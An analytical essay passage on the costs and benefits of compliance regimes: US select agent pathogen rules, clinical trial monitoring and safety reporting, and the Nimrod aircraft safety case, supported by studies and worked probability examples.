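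Attacks are also too rare for their absence to prove much. Suppose the chance of a serious attack with a stolen pathogen would be 2% a year without the rules, and the rules halve it. (Both figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) The chance of seeing no attack in 20 years would be 67% without the rules and 82% with them, so two decades without an attack would be only weak evidence that the rules work. Yet if an attack cost $10 billion, cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point would be worth $100 million a year. The record of attacks could therefore fail to show a benefit large enough to justify a lot of compliance.

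The same uncertainty means the rules' critics could also be right. Anthrax and many other select agents occur in nature, and a person with some microbiological training can isolate them without entering a registered laboratory. Controls on access should matter most for agents that are hard to find elsewhere, such as smallpox, which no longer circulates. For the others, the rules may mainly hinder people who lack the skill or patience to collect their own. That still has some value, as Harris's order for plague suggests.

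Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators working under the rules agreed that these agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part. Many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Their support for regulation is some evidence in its favour, because they have reason to complain about the rules and no obvious reason to praise them. However, they can't observe prevented attacks any better than officials can.

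### Later evaluations

The National Academies committee was most critical of the inventories. The rules borrowed their approach from the control of radioactive material, where a missing quantity shows that something is wrong. That approach doesn't work for microbes because they multiply. A government review in 2015 recommended that laboratories keep matching their records to physical vials, as a matter of good management, but that inspectors stop asking for volumes or concentrations of living agents. Measuring the volume in a frozen tube is a clear example of compliance that achieves less than the research it displaces, especially since thawing the tube can damage the sample.

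The committee also criticised inspections because several agencies might apply different standards and treat minor and severe violations alike. It reported that some scientists had destroyed collections of microbes, including irreplaceable samples, rather than comply. Morse, however, says the programme worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

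Berger and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories. Cost had been a major factor in many decisions to give up select agents. Public health and veterinary laboratories had particular trouble with the 2012 rules because their staff share open rooms, so nearly everyone would have had to go through the suitability programme. Some research laboratories had stopped hiring foreign scientists, whose clearance took longest, and several had cut back visits by outside researchers. Contract laboratories passed their security costs on to the government, which then got less research for the same budget. The researchers conducted few interviews and did not try to estimate totals. They noted that little, if any, data existed on the research or expertise lost.

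The programme shrank from more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012 to 230 facilities and 8,902 people at the end of 2024. The three laboratories that withdrew in 2024 all said they no longer needed the agents, but a laboratory that finds the rules too expensive could truthfully say the same. The decline improves safety by leaving fewer places from which a pathogen can escape or be stolen, but it also leaves fewer trained people and laboratories to help in an outbreak.

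### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The National Academies' 2025 options also follow the principle of matching the rules to the risk. Doing so depends on which agents are listed, and the government has been slow to change the list. In January 2016 the two departments considered removing several agents, including two species of *Brucella* and the Pasteur strain of anthrax, but all of them were still listed at the end of 2024. The two *Brucella* species and the Pasteur strain were among the four agents that CDC-supervised laboratories registered most often, so much of the programme's work concerned agents that officials had considered removing. A revised list took effect on 16 January 2025, about a year after the CDC proposed changes.

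In the summer of 2026 the government adopted a separate policy on which risky pathogen studies it will fund. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation are concerned about the policy's vague wording. Vague rules can add overhead because a cautious university may send harmless projects for review.

In September 2026 the CDC proposed a new form for laboratories that discover select agents they didn't know they had. This has happened at least 100 times since 2003, often because a scientist left or a label carried an obsolete name. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, reports the CDC's estimate that all the select agent programme's forms and records take 8,919 hours a year, up from about 3,500. Part of the increase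 corrects earlier underestimates. Even if the 230 registered laboratories did all of this work, the average would be 39 hours each, or about one working week. This is hard to reconcile with researchers' accounts of work that took twice as long, but the estimate covers only paperwork, not the months a new scientist waits for clearance or the money a laboratory spends on a third locked barrier.

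## Clinical trial monitoring: checking every record or checking a sample

In a drug trial, the sponsor (the company or university responsible for the trial) does most of the checking, whereas government inspectors do much of it under the pathogen rules. The sponsor sends staff to the hospitals that treat the patients. From the 1990s, many sponsors had these staff compare every figure a hospital reported with the patient's original records. This is one of the few kinds of compliance work that have had a proper experimental test. Researchers assigned some hospitals to heavy checking and others to light checking, then counted the violations that remained.

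### What happens on a site visit

A large trial runs at dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics, known as sites, and monitors visit them for the sponsor. Monitors confirm that the patients exist and signed the right consent forms, inspect the pharmacy that stores the trial drug, and review the site's file of trial documents. They may also train staff or ask why recruitment is slow.

Monitors often spend much of the visit on source data verification, which means comparing the data reported in the trial with the original patient records. For example, a nurse writes a patient's blood pressure in the medical notes and later copies it into the trial's case report form. If the monitor finds 142 in the notes and 124 in the form, they raise a query, and the site corrects the form or explains the difference. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre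 cancer trial (PROTECT)*, report that two experienced data managers needed an average of 51 minutes per patient to check about four forms. Some trials use ten times as many forms per patient.

This catches copying mistakes. It can't catch a reading the nurse took wrongly, and it is weak against fraud, because a dishonest site writes both the notes and the form. To learn whether staff followed the protocol (the trial's written plan), a monitor has to read the notes for meaning and ask, for example, whether the doctor cut the dose after a bad blood test. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* that monitors who concentrated on matching figures often overlooked systematic problems of this kind.

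### Why sponsors checked everything

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry representatives, sets the international standard for drug trials in its guideline on good clinical practice. In the 1996 version, it told sponsors that "in general there is a need for on-site monitoring". It did not specify how much of the data monitors had to verify, and it allowed sponsors to verify a statistical sample. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, say that site visits became standard through this guidance and after some high-profile cases of data fraud. Many sponsors went further and aimed to check all the data.

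Academic groups followed the same standard, but most didn't rely on on-site monitoring. CTTI (2021) summarises a survey of sponsors by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a US partnership that works on trial methods. At least 80% of companies and their contractors relied on on-site monitoring, against fewer than 33% of academic and government groups. The reasons sponsors gave for their choice of method didn't appear to rest on evidence. But academic groups have less money, and regulators never see many of their trials, so their lighter checking may partly reflect lighter scrutiny.

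Source data verification is usually said to cost up to 25% of a sponsor's whole trial budget. That figure is an old upper limit, based on drug companies' own estimates in a 2009 survey in Sweden by Funning and colleagues. Researchers later measured the cost of yearly monitoring visits to some sites in START, an international HIV treatment trial. The 469 visits took 16,599 hours of staff time and cost just over $2 million including travel, or about $4,300 each.

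### What full checking corrects

Verification may find few errors. In a trial of 11 Covid-19 treatments, one of the funders asked for verification after the treatment arms had closed, when it could no longer protect the patients in them. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) reports that the check found errors in 1,234 of 340,532 data fields from 333 patients, or 0.36%. Stenning and colleagues also cite an analysis by Sheetz and colleagues (2014) as evidence that checking every item has limited value.

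Most copying errors have little effect on a trial's result. Suppose 20% of untreated patients die and 15% of treated ones, and staff record 1% of all outcomes wrongly. The recorded death rates become 20.6% and 15.7%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.9. Errors that favour one group are far more harmful, as when doctors who know which patients got the drug judge their recovery more generously. But those errors usually enter the notes before anyone copies them, so checking the trial records against the notes would not catch them.

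In the trials studied so far, the errors found by checking records against their sources have hardly affected the conclusions. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith and colleagues, 2012) used unusually good data from a British trial with 533 patients. The trial's managers decided near its end to verify all the data, which left complete data sets from before and after the check. Klatte, who led the main review of research on monitoring, counts this among several retrospective studies with the same result.

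*Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a literature review, found no absolute measure of how accurate verification is, so nobody knows how many serious errors a lighter scheme would miss. That is a reasonable argument against reducing checks on the basis of this evidence, but nobody knows how many errors full checking misses either. Brosteanu and colleagues did measure missed problems for one item, the consent process. Where monitors had reported no problem, independent auditors found a problem in 7.0% of cases after full checking and in 8.7% after lighter checking.

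Lighter checking doesn't always save money either. Fougerou-Leurent and colleagues (2019), whose study Klatte describes, processed the forms of 126 patients twice, drawing on six studies run from a French hospital. Verifying every field took 317 hours, and verifying only the key ones took 140. The lighter method left errors in 1.47% of all data and 0.78% of key data. It also led to 587 extra queries during later data cleaning, which took 294 hours to resolve and made the method €3,081 more expensive. The researchers estimated that site coordinators did a third of this query work, so the sponsor's monitors had saved time partly by shifting work to people who look after the trial's patients. Some of the extra work was probably due to inexperience with a new method.

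### The experiments on monitoring

Four studies compared ways of monitoring trials while they were under way. Two were ADAMON, by Brosteanu and colleagues, and TEMPER, by Stenning and colleagues. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) describes the third, which was carried out inside START. The fourth, the French OPTIMON study, had appeared only as a conference presentation when Klatte's team reviewed it.

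| Study | Comparison | Size | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Full checking against visits matched to risk | 11 academic trials, 156 audited sites, 1,618 patients | Patients with a major violation still present at a later audit | 64% with full checking, 59% with lighter |
| OPTIMON | Full checking against visits matched to risk | 22 studies, 68 sites, 759 patients | Patients with a major violation left after monitoring | 34% with full checking, 40% with lighter |
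| TEMPER | Sites with warning signs against similar sites without them | 3 cancer trials, 42 pairs of visits | Sites with a new major or critical finding | 88% with warning signs, 81% without |
| START | Yearly visits against none | 1 HIV trial, 196 sites, 4,371 patients | Patients with a violation or late report that monitoring detected | 6.4% with visits, 3.8% without |

ADAMON is the strongest of them. Its researchers randomly assigned the sites within each trial. At half the sites, monitors verified all data for all patients, while at the others the amount of monitoring depended on the trial's risk and the site's record. In a trial of intermediate risk, a site with noticeable problems got at least three visits a year and checks on key data for half its patients, while a site without problems got about one visit and checks on a fifth. Low-risk trials got a single visit per site. Monitors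 still had to check every patient's consent form. Auditors who didn't know which scheme a site had been under then examined the records. Full checking took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

ADAMON was a non-inferiority study, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated that full checking had almost no effect on the share of patients with major violations. Their results were compatible with a reduction of at most 8.2 percentage points.

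After monitors had verified every figure, 64% of patients still had a major violation on file, whereas the researchers had planned for 5% to 10%. The researchers saw monitors correct some problems but found no sign that visits prevented new ones, since patients who joined a site later did not have consistently better records than earlier patients. They partly blamed the protocols, some of whose rules were needlessly complicated or ambiguous. In 227 cases, for instance, staff had ignored a rule for changing the treatment. Verifying records doesn't make a rule practical for busy doctors. Some violations broke the wording of a rule without harming what it was meant to protect.

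OPTIMON points slightly the other way, with an estimated difference of 8% in favour of full checking. The upper limit was 22%, above the 11% margin the researchers had set, so they failed to show that the lighter scheme was good enough. They did not show that it was worse either, and with 759 patients the study was too small to settle the question. Full checking cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

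*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a review led by Klatte for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled ADAMON and OPTIMON. The risk of a remaining major violation was 1.03 times as high under lighter monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers were "moderately certain" that the lighter approach is no worse. But the interval allows for a risk up to a third higher, and the reviewers accept in the fuller text that formally showing the lighter approach is no worse would take more studies. Neither cost comparison counted extra work at the coordinating centres.

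TEMPER tested the narrower question of whether central staff can tell remotely which sites need a visit. They used warning signs such as slow answers to queries or an unusual rate of reported side effects. These signs barely separated bad sites from good ones, mainly because of re-consent. When new information about a drug's side effects emerges, sites may have to get each patient to sign a new form, and lapses in doing so made up about half of all major and critical findings. Excluding those lapses, 86% of flagged sites had a major or critical finding, against 60% of the comparison sites. Stenning and colleagues note that an immediate letter may sometimes serve patients better than a signature at their next appointment. In those cases, patients learn of a new danger later because the site waits to document their consent.

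Cragg and colleagues (2021) reviewed the findings from the TEMPER visits in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*. According to Klatte, they judged that central staff could in theory have detected or prevented 98% of the findings without a visit.

START seems to favour visits, but the result is hard to interpret because nobody independently audited the sites that got no visits, whereas ADAMON's auditors examined sites under both schemes in the same way. START's visited sites may have had more violations on record simply because someone went to look. At those sites, about 55 more patients had a recorded violation or late report than the unvisited sites' rate would predict, and the visits cost roughly $37,000 for each of these extra patients. Most of the violations concerned consent paperwork, and follow-up found nobody who had joined without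 proper consent. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

### What the experiments show about patient safety

A count that combines minor faults, such as undated signatures, with serious ones, such as unreported heart attacks, can hide important differences. In ADAMON, 18% of patients under each scheme had some fault in the reporting of serious adverse events, such as a hospital admission. But among events that sites had reported late or never, 18% were still unreported after full checking, compared with 31% after lighter checking (23 of 128 and 50 of 162). The extra visits therefore seem to have turned some missing reports into late ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because these are raw counts from trials of different kinds, and the researchers warn that the schemes can be compared only within each trial.

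The pattern was similar in START, where monitors found severe or hospital-related events reported more than six months late for 34 patients at visited sites and 19 at the others. These counts don't show whether timely reports would have changed anyone's treatment, and many adverse event reports carry little information.

Eligibility is the other weak spot. Confirming that a patient is eligible, for example that their kidneys work well enough for the trial drug, usually means reading a lot of their notes. In OPTIMON, 12% of patients had a major eligibility violation under lighter monitoring and 6% under full checking. In START, monitors found 12 ineligible patients at visited sites and one elsewhere. ADAMON found no such difference, and the numbers in START are tiny, but monitors should probably keep spending their time on eligibility and serious events. OPTIMON's experience with consent suggests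 that remote checks could do part of this cheaply. Its staff checked consent forms remotely under the lighter scheme, and consent was the one area where that scheme did better, with violations for 7% of patients against 10% under full checking.

These studies could provide little evidence about fraud, one of the concerns that led to full checking. Nobody detected any in START. If one site in 500 invented its data, a trial with 196 sites would have about a two-in-three chance of including no such site.

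### The 2025 guideline: the sponsor decides what is critical

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency both encouraged lighter, targeted monitoring in 2013, and a revision of the ICH standard followed in 2016. The new version, E6(R3), applies risk-proportionate oversight to the whole conduct of a trial, so that oversight increases with the harm at stake and the chance of error. It took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. The FDA issued its final guidance that September (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). In Britain, amended regulations took full effect on 28 April 2026, according to the government's *Clinical trials for medicines*.

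The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) requires a sponsor to identify the factors that are "critical to quality", meaning those likely to have a meaningful effect on participants' rights, safety and well-being or on the reliability of the results. In a cancer trial that measures survival, the date of death would qualify, but a temperature reading in the third week probably wouldn't. For each risk to a critical factor, the sponsor considers how likely the harm is, how easily someone would detect it and how much damage it would do, then chooses controls in proportion. Where it makes sense, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance, such as a limit on how many patients may miss the main measurement.

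The sponsor makes these judgements, and no regulator supplies a list of critical data. The sponsor also decides which departures from the protocol count as important, and describes its approach in the final trial report. A company could abuse this discretion by classing awkward data as unimportant, and it has a commercial reason to. But the people who designed the trial are best placed to know which data its conclusion depends on, and a fixed list would soon become another form to fill in. The sponsor must also avoid unnecessary procedures, data collection and burdens on participants or investigators. Brosteanu and colleagues concluded that complicated protocols contributed to the high rate of violations, so this duty might prevent some violations that verification can't.

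### Why sponsors still check too much

Sponsors have only partly moved to central and risk-based monitoring. A 2026 survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found that up to 75% of large sponsors and 51% of small ones were fully or partly using these methods. ICON, a contract research company that sells these services, reports the figures in *Where monitoring models are heading* (2026) and adds that 43% of respondents were still piloting the methods or had adopted them only partly.

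The change came earlier in British universities. Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring in practice*, report that 36 of 37 academic trials units used central monitoring to guide or supplement their visits in 2018. But a trial can lighten its monitoring without assessing the risks. *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials* (2023) covers 386 published trial protocols that described their monitoring, and only 19 mentioned a risk assessment. Other trials may have done one without reporting it.

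Some people remain cautious about reducing monitoring because they worry about quality. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) reports that the three monitors at a Basel hospital's trials unit saw the advantages of fewer visits but feared missing systematic errors. Their 214 visits had produced 2,961 findings, 95% of them about administration or patients' rights.

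Fear of inspectors is the other common explanation, though the evidence is indirect. ICON expects sponsors to become more confident as regulators show that they accept data from trials monitored in other ways, which implies that some sponsors are waiting for that reassurance. How inspectors grade faults may also matter. Stenning and colleagues believe their own grading resembled the regulators'. They point out that such grading typically treats a fault affecting a single patient as important, although only an accumulation of such faults is likely to affect the trial. A sponsor who sensibly tolerates a few missing signatures can therefore still receive major findings.

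Suppose, for illustration, that full verification costs $5 million more than checking a sample. The sponsor thinks sampling adds one percentage point to the chance that an inspector's objection will delay the drug's approval, and a delay would cost $600 million in sales. The expected loss from sampling is $6 million, more than the $5 million it saves, so the sponsor has an incentive to pay for full verification even if it does nothing for patients. Rockwell described the same imbalance in audits of US universities.

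E6(R3) changes this calculation less than it might seem to. A sponsor who follows the new guideline has to defend its choice of what to leave unchecked to an inspector who arrives after something has gone wrong, which a sponsor who verified everything never had to do. The duty to avoid unnecessary burden also gives inspectors grounds to object to excessive checking, but until they do, over-checking remains safer for the sponsor.

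## Drug trial safety reports that carried little information

If a patient in a drug trial has a serious, unexpected medical event that the drug may have caused, the sponsor sends an expedited safety report to regulators and to investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site. These reports let a doctor at one hospital learn of a dangerous reaction at another before giving the next dose. But sponsors over-report for much the same reason that they over-check records on site visits. When FDA officials examined the reports reaching their cancer office in 2015, they found that few were useful.

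### From one patient to every investigator

If a patient in a cancer trial is hospitalized with liver failure, the investigator must report it to the sponsor immediately, whatever the likely cause, and assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. To decide whether the event requires a safety report, the sponsor applies three tests from the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), which still governs these reports. The event must be serious, which covers death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects. It must be unexpected, so the investigator brochure (the sponsor's summary of what it knows about the drug) either doesn't list it or lists only a milder or less specific version. And there must be evidence suggesting that the drug caused it.

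If the event passes all three tests, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to notify the FDA and every investigator to whom it supplies the drug, including those in other trials. If the event killed the patient or put them at immediate risk of death, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days. The sponsor must also look up its earlier reports of similar events and analyse the new event in light of them.

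FDA reviewers use the reports to track a drug's risks, and the agency can halt a trial that looks too dangerous. Under FDA guidance from December 2025, investigators should review every report they receive (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*). Under NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*, they must also forward every report to the ethics board (IRB). An IND is the application a sponsor files to test a new drug on people. In a diagram from CTTI's *IND Safety Reporting Final Rule* (2010), the path ends with patients, who should hear about significant new findings.

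A safety report can take more time to read and file across all trial sites than to prepare. According to FDAnews' *FDA Estimates Annual IND Safety Reports at 25,000* (2009), the FDA estimated that sponsors sent more than 25,000 reports and follow-ups a year and spent 809,000 hours on them, or about 32 hours each. If a report goes to 200 sites and someone at each spends 15 minutes reading and filing it, the sites spend 50 hours on it in total.

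### What officials found in 160 reports

The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014, about 70 every working day. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016), a study by FDA officials, examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives the breakdown. Of the 160 reports, 54% concerned events already listed in the brochure or the drug's label, so they did not count as unexpected. Only 38 reports passed all three tests, and 16 of those concerned "anticipated" events, which such patients often suffer anyway. The remaining 22 reports, or 14% of the sample, were informative.

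With a sample of 160, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 20%. The judges worked for the agency whose rule the sponsors had failed to follow, so they weren't neutral, but it is easy to check whether a brochure lists an event. The share is probably lowest in cancer trials, because the patients are very ill and suffer many serious events unrelated to the drug. It could be much higher for asthma drugs, say. Still, 14% of 17,686 is about 2,400 useful warnings a year, which is a good reason to keep expedited reporting and look for a way to get those warnings without the other 15,000 reports.

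Trial sites also had to handle the large volume of reports. CTTI, the partnership on trial methods, surveyed 201 staff at cancer trial sites in late 2014. Of the 186 who estimated how long it took to manage the reports, 39% answered more than 20 hours a month and 20% answered less than five (CTTI, 2016). Twenty hours a month is about an eighth of a full-time job. Most respondents worked at sites with more than 30 active cancer trials, where 20 hours would come to less than 40 minutes per trial, though the busiest sites may have spent far more than 20 hours. The survey can't establish the average time spent, because CTTI circulated it through professional networks and doesn't know how many people saw it.

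Respondents saw little use in reports that didn't lead to a change in the trial's protocol or consent form. *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting* (Perez, Finnigan and colleagues, 2016) used the same survey to study the websites where sponsors post reports. About half of the investigators had difficulty accessing them, often because each sponsor required its own password. Many staff had blocked the notification emails, which saves time but could cause a site to miss an important warning.

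### Why sponsors send too many

A sponsor that fails to report a real reaction risks trouble with inspectors, and lawsuits if more patients suffer the same harm, while sending a useless report only takes some staff time. The FDA's figure of 32 hours per report comes to $2,400 at $75 an hour, roughly the rate the agency used for clinical staff. If a missed reaction would cost the sponsor $50 million (an invented figure), it saves money on average by sending any report with more than about a one-in-20,000 chance of mattering. The sponsor's calculation leaves out the readers' 50 hours.

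The FDA's cost estimate for its 2010 rule also left out the time spent reading reports. The estimate, less than $0.7 million a year, covered the hours sponsors would spend preparing additional reports. Commenters had complained that an earlier estimate ignored investigators and ethics boards. The FDA replied that it had dropped the wording they objected to and now expected fewer reports.

Sponsors also told CTTI that they didn't like to overrule investigators, who had seen the patient. If an investigator blames the drug and the sponsor disagrees, a lawyer could later accuse the sponsor of hiding the case. FDA officials and investigators at an expert meeting summarised in CTTI (2015) urged sponsors to judge for themselves whether the drug was responsible, since only the sponsor has the data from every site. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often (Pink Sheet, *Industry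 Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*). They will probably continue while an unnecessary report does them so little harm, and the new duties on AI developers to report incidents could create the same incentive.

### How a real danger gets harder to see

Suppose a new cancer drug causes six cases of liver injury a year across its trials. Other patients in the trials develop liver injury for unrelated reasons, for example because their cancer has spread to the liver. If sponsors filter out most of the unrelated cases, reviewers might see four cases a year without the drug's six and ten with them. The table shows what happens as sponsors filter less. The last column assumes that unrelated cases occur independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

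| Unrelated reports in a normal year | Reports once the drug adds six | Probability of a total at least that high by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 36 | 42 | 18% |
| 144 | 150 | 32% |

If reviewers expect four reports in a year and receive ten, the six extra reports should worry them. If they expect 144 and receive 150, the six extra look like normal variation, although the drug is injuring just as many people.

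Reviewers can also learn from a detailed case description, which may suggest that the drug caused the injury if, for instance, the injury began soon after the first dose and the patient had no other risk factors. But reading descriptions carefully takes time. A reviewer with ten hours for 100 reports has six minutes for each, but would have about 43 minutes for each if they received only the 14 informative ones.

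It is unknown how often uninformative reports have hidden a real danger. The FDA wrote in 2010 only that there may have been over-reporting that complicated or delayed its detection of safety problems.

### The 2010 rule

The FDA's first attempt at reform would have made the problem worse. In 2003 it proposed that sponsors report any serious, unexpected event for which they could not rule out the drug as a cause. Sponsors can hardly ever rule that out, and industry commenters predicted that the change would produce two to ten times as many reports. Three commenters supported the broad wording because it was cautious, but the FDA abandoned it.

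The final rule, which took effect in March 2011, requires evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event, and it gives examples. A single case is enough if the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause of it, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more cases can also be enough if drugs are not a well-known cause but the event is uncommon in the patients under study, such as a ruptured tendon. If the event is common among such patients, the sponsor should pool the cases and report them only if they occur more often in patients on the drug than in a comparison group.

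The FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a long osteoporosis trial of elderly people. Some participants will have heart attacks whatever the drug does, so a report of one doesn't show whether the drug caused it. But 30 heart attacks among patients on the drug, against 12 in an equally large placebo group, would be hard to attribute to chance. The FDA encourages sponsors to list such events in the protocol beforehand and monitor the totals instead of reporting each case.

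One commenter warned that this would give companies a loophole for under-reporting. The concern is reasonable, since a company that wants its drug approved has a motive to judge the evidence weak. The FDA answered that naming the events in advance would make sponsors more vigilant. Greater vigilance seems most likely where someone independent of the trial team examines the totals.

### Why the reports kept coming

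The FDA expected the rule to cut the number of reports by about 90%. Instead, the average number per drug application in its cancer office rose slightly. But many sponsors told CTTI that they had cut their individual reports by 40% to 75%. Both could be true if the companies that answered were mostly the ones that had changed their reporting, but the FDA's count is better evidence of what its reviewers received.

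One reason for the lack of change may be that the rule's main test was hardly new. The FDA said the criteria were the same as before and that it had only clarified what counts as evidence. Sponsors that had been sending doubtful cases out of fear still had the same reason to be afraid. Sponsors asked the FDA for worked examples, a threshold at which a difference between groups becomes reportable, and clarity about what would happen if they judged wrongly.

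They also blamed differences between countries. Countries can differ over which cases they want reported, and it is simpler for a global company to send every report to every country. The deadlines aren't the problem, since *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) found the same seven- and 15-day limits for trials in the United States, Canada, the European Union, Japan and China.

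Two companies sent far fewer reports under the same rule. Merck cut its reports by 90%. It recruited doctors who supported the change, reviewed its past reports and trained staff on how much evidence of causation a report needs. Eli Lilly cut its reports by 50% to 80%, partly by having a team unconnected with the trial compare events between treatment groups. According to CTTI's 2016 results, which appear to describe the same two companies without naming them, the larger cut took only six weeks and the support of senior managers was essential. Companies that had fully adopted the rule treated a case with insufficient information as unrelated to the drug, which reverses the cautious default. That probably accounts for much of the reduction, but it could also lead a company to miss a real reaction. The figures don't show whether any of the reports the companies stopped sending would have mattered.

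### Guidance up to 2026

The FDA issued guidance on the rule in 2012 and drafts on pooled analysis in 2015 and 2021. It published the final version in December 2025, 15 years after the rule. Pooling had been difficult partly because most large trials are blinded, meaning neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. Someone has to break the blind to compare the groups, and a leaked result can bias the trial. The final guidance reduces the need to break the blind and adds advice for small programmes and rare diseases, according to FDA (2025). Eglovitch reports that it also gives sponsors more freedom to choose who does the comparison. These changes make pooling easier, but the penalty for a missed report stays the same, and sponsors don't have to follow guidance.

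The FDA has also made electronic submission mandatory from 1 October 2026, according to Bernaus and Bournissen. A standard format should help reviewers sort and search the reports. It might also make the reports easier to submit, which would give sponsors even less reason to send fewer.

British trial staff describe similar pressures. For *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026) held four focus groups with 23 people from university trials units between July 2024 and March 2025. Participants felt caught between reporting in proportion to the risk and fearing that somebody would later judge their decisions inadequate. With 23 volunteers, the study can't measure how common this fear is. The US evidence Thompson and colleagues cite on the 2010 rule comes from surveys around 2015, so it can't show whether later guidance helped.

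Britain has since tried a different remedy. Under the amended regulations of April 2026, sponsors still report suspected unexpected serious reactions to the medicines regulator but no longer to the ethics committee. That saves the committee reading time even if sponsors, out of fear, send as many reports as before.

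## The Nimrod aircraft safety case: a document that replaced the analysis

In drug trials, thousands of uninformative reports made real dangers harder to see. The British officials who managed the Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, missed a danger because they took its finished safety case as proof that somebody had looked for the dangers and dealt with them. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

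### The fire

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw it explode, killing all 14 people on board. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

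Charles Haddon-Cave, then an aviation barrister, led the government's inquiry into the loss, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and seeped into a bay containing a 400-degree hot-air pipe, the cross-feed duct. Engineers had created this hazard in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, a cooling system that drew air from it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

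If this account is right, the accident could have happened without any part breaking. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* puts the chance that no component failed at 50% or higher. Maintenance crews look for worn and broken parts, so they could have done their jobs perfectly and still missed the danger. Finding it required an analysis of the design, which the safety case was supposed to ensure.

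### How the safety case was produced

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

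Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had faced a 5% chance of such a fire each year, the RAF would still have had about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old, and at the same yearly risk the chance of 15 years without a fire would be nearly half. The RAF had also already lost at least three Nimrods, one after a fire that nobody could put out.

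People who believe they are writing down something they already know have little reason to check it. The regulator's manual lists what the authors got wrong about the bay where the fire started:

| Subject | What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| Cross-feed duct | In use only while the engines started | In use routinely throughout the flight |
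| Insulation | It kept the outside of the ducting cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006 |

At the safety case's leak rate, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks. Even if the rate applied to each coupling separately, and each aircraft had a hundred couplings, 30 leaks would have taken 300,000 flying hours, equivalent to 34 aircraft flying day and night all year. Any maintenance engineer could have pointed out that the figure was wrong, and any crew member could have corrected the entry on the duct, but hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case existed.

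BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still "Open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the cross-feed duct, hazard H73, was in both groups. The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, accuses BAE Systems of deliberately concealing from its customer how many hazards it had left "Open" or "Unclassified".

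The customer could have found this out by reading the reports, but its project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". If three reviewers each miss a serious flaw one time in five and judge independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If the second and third sign because the first did, all three will miss it 20% of the time.

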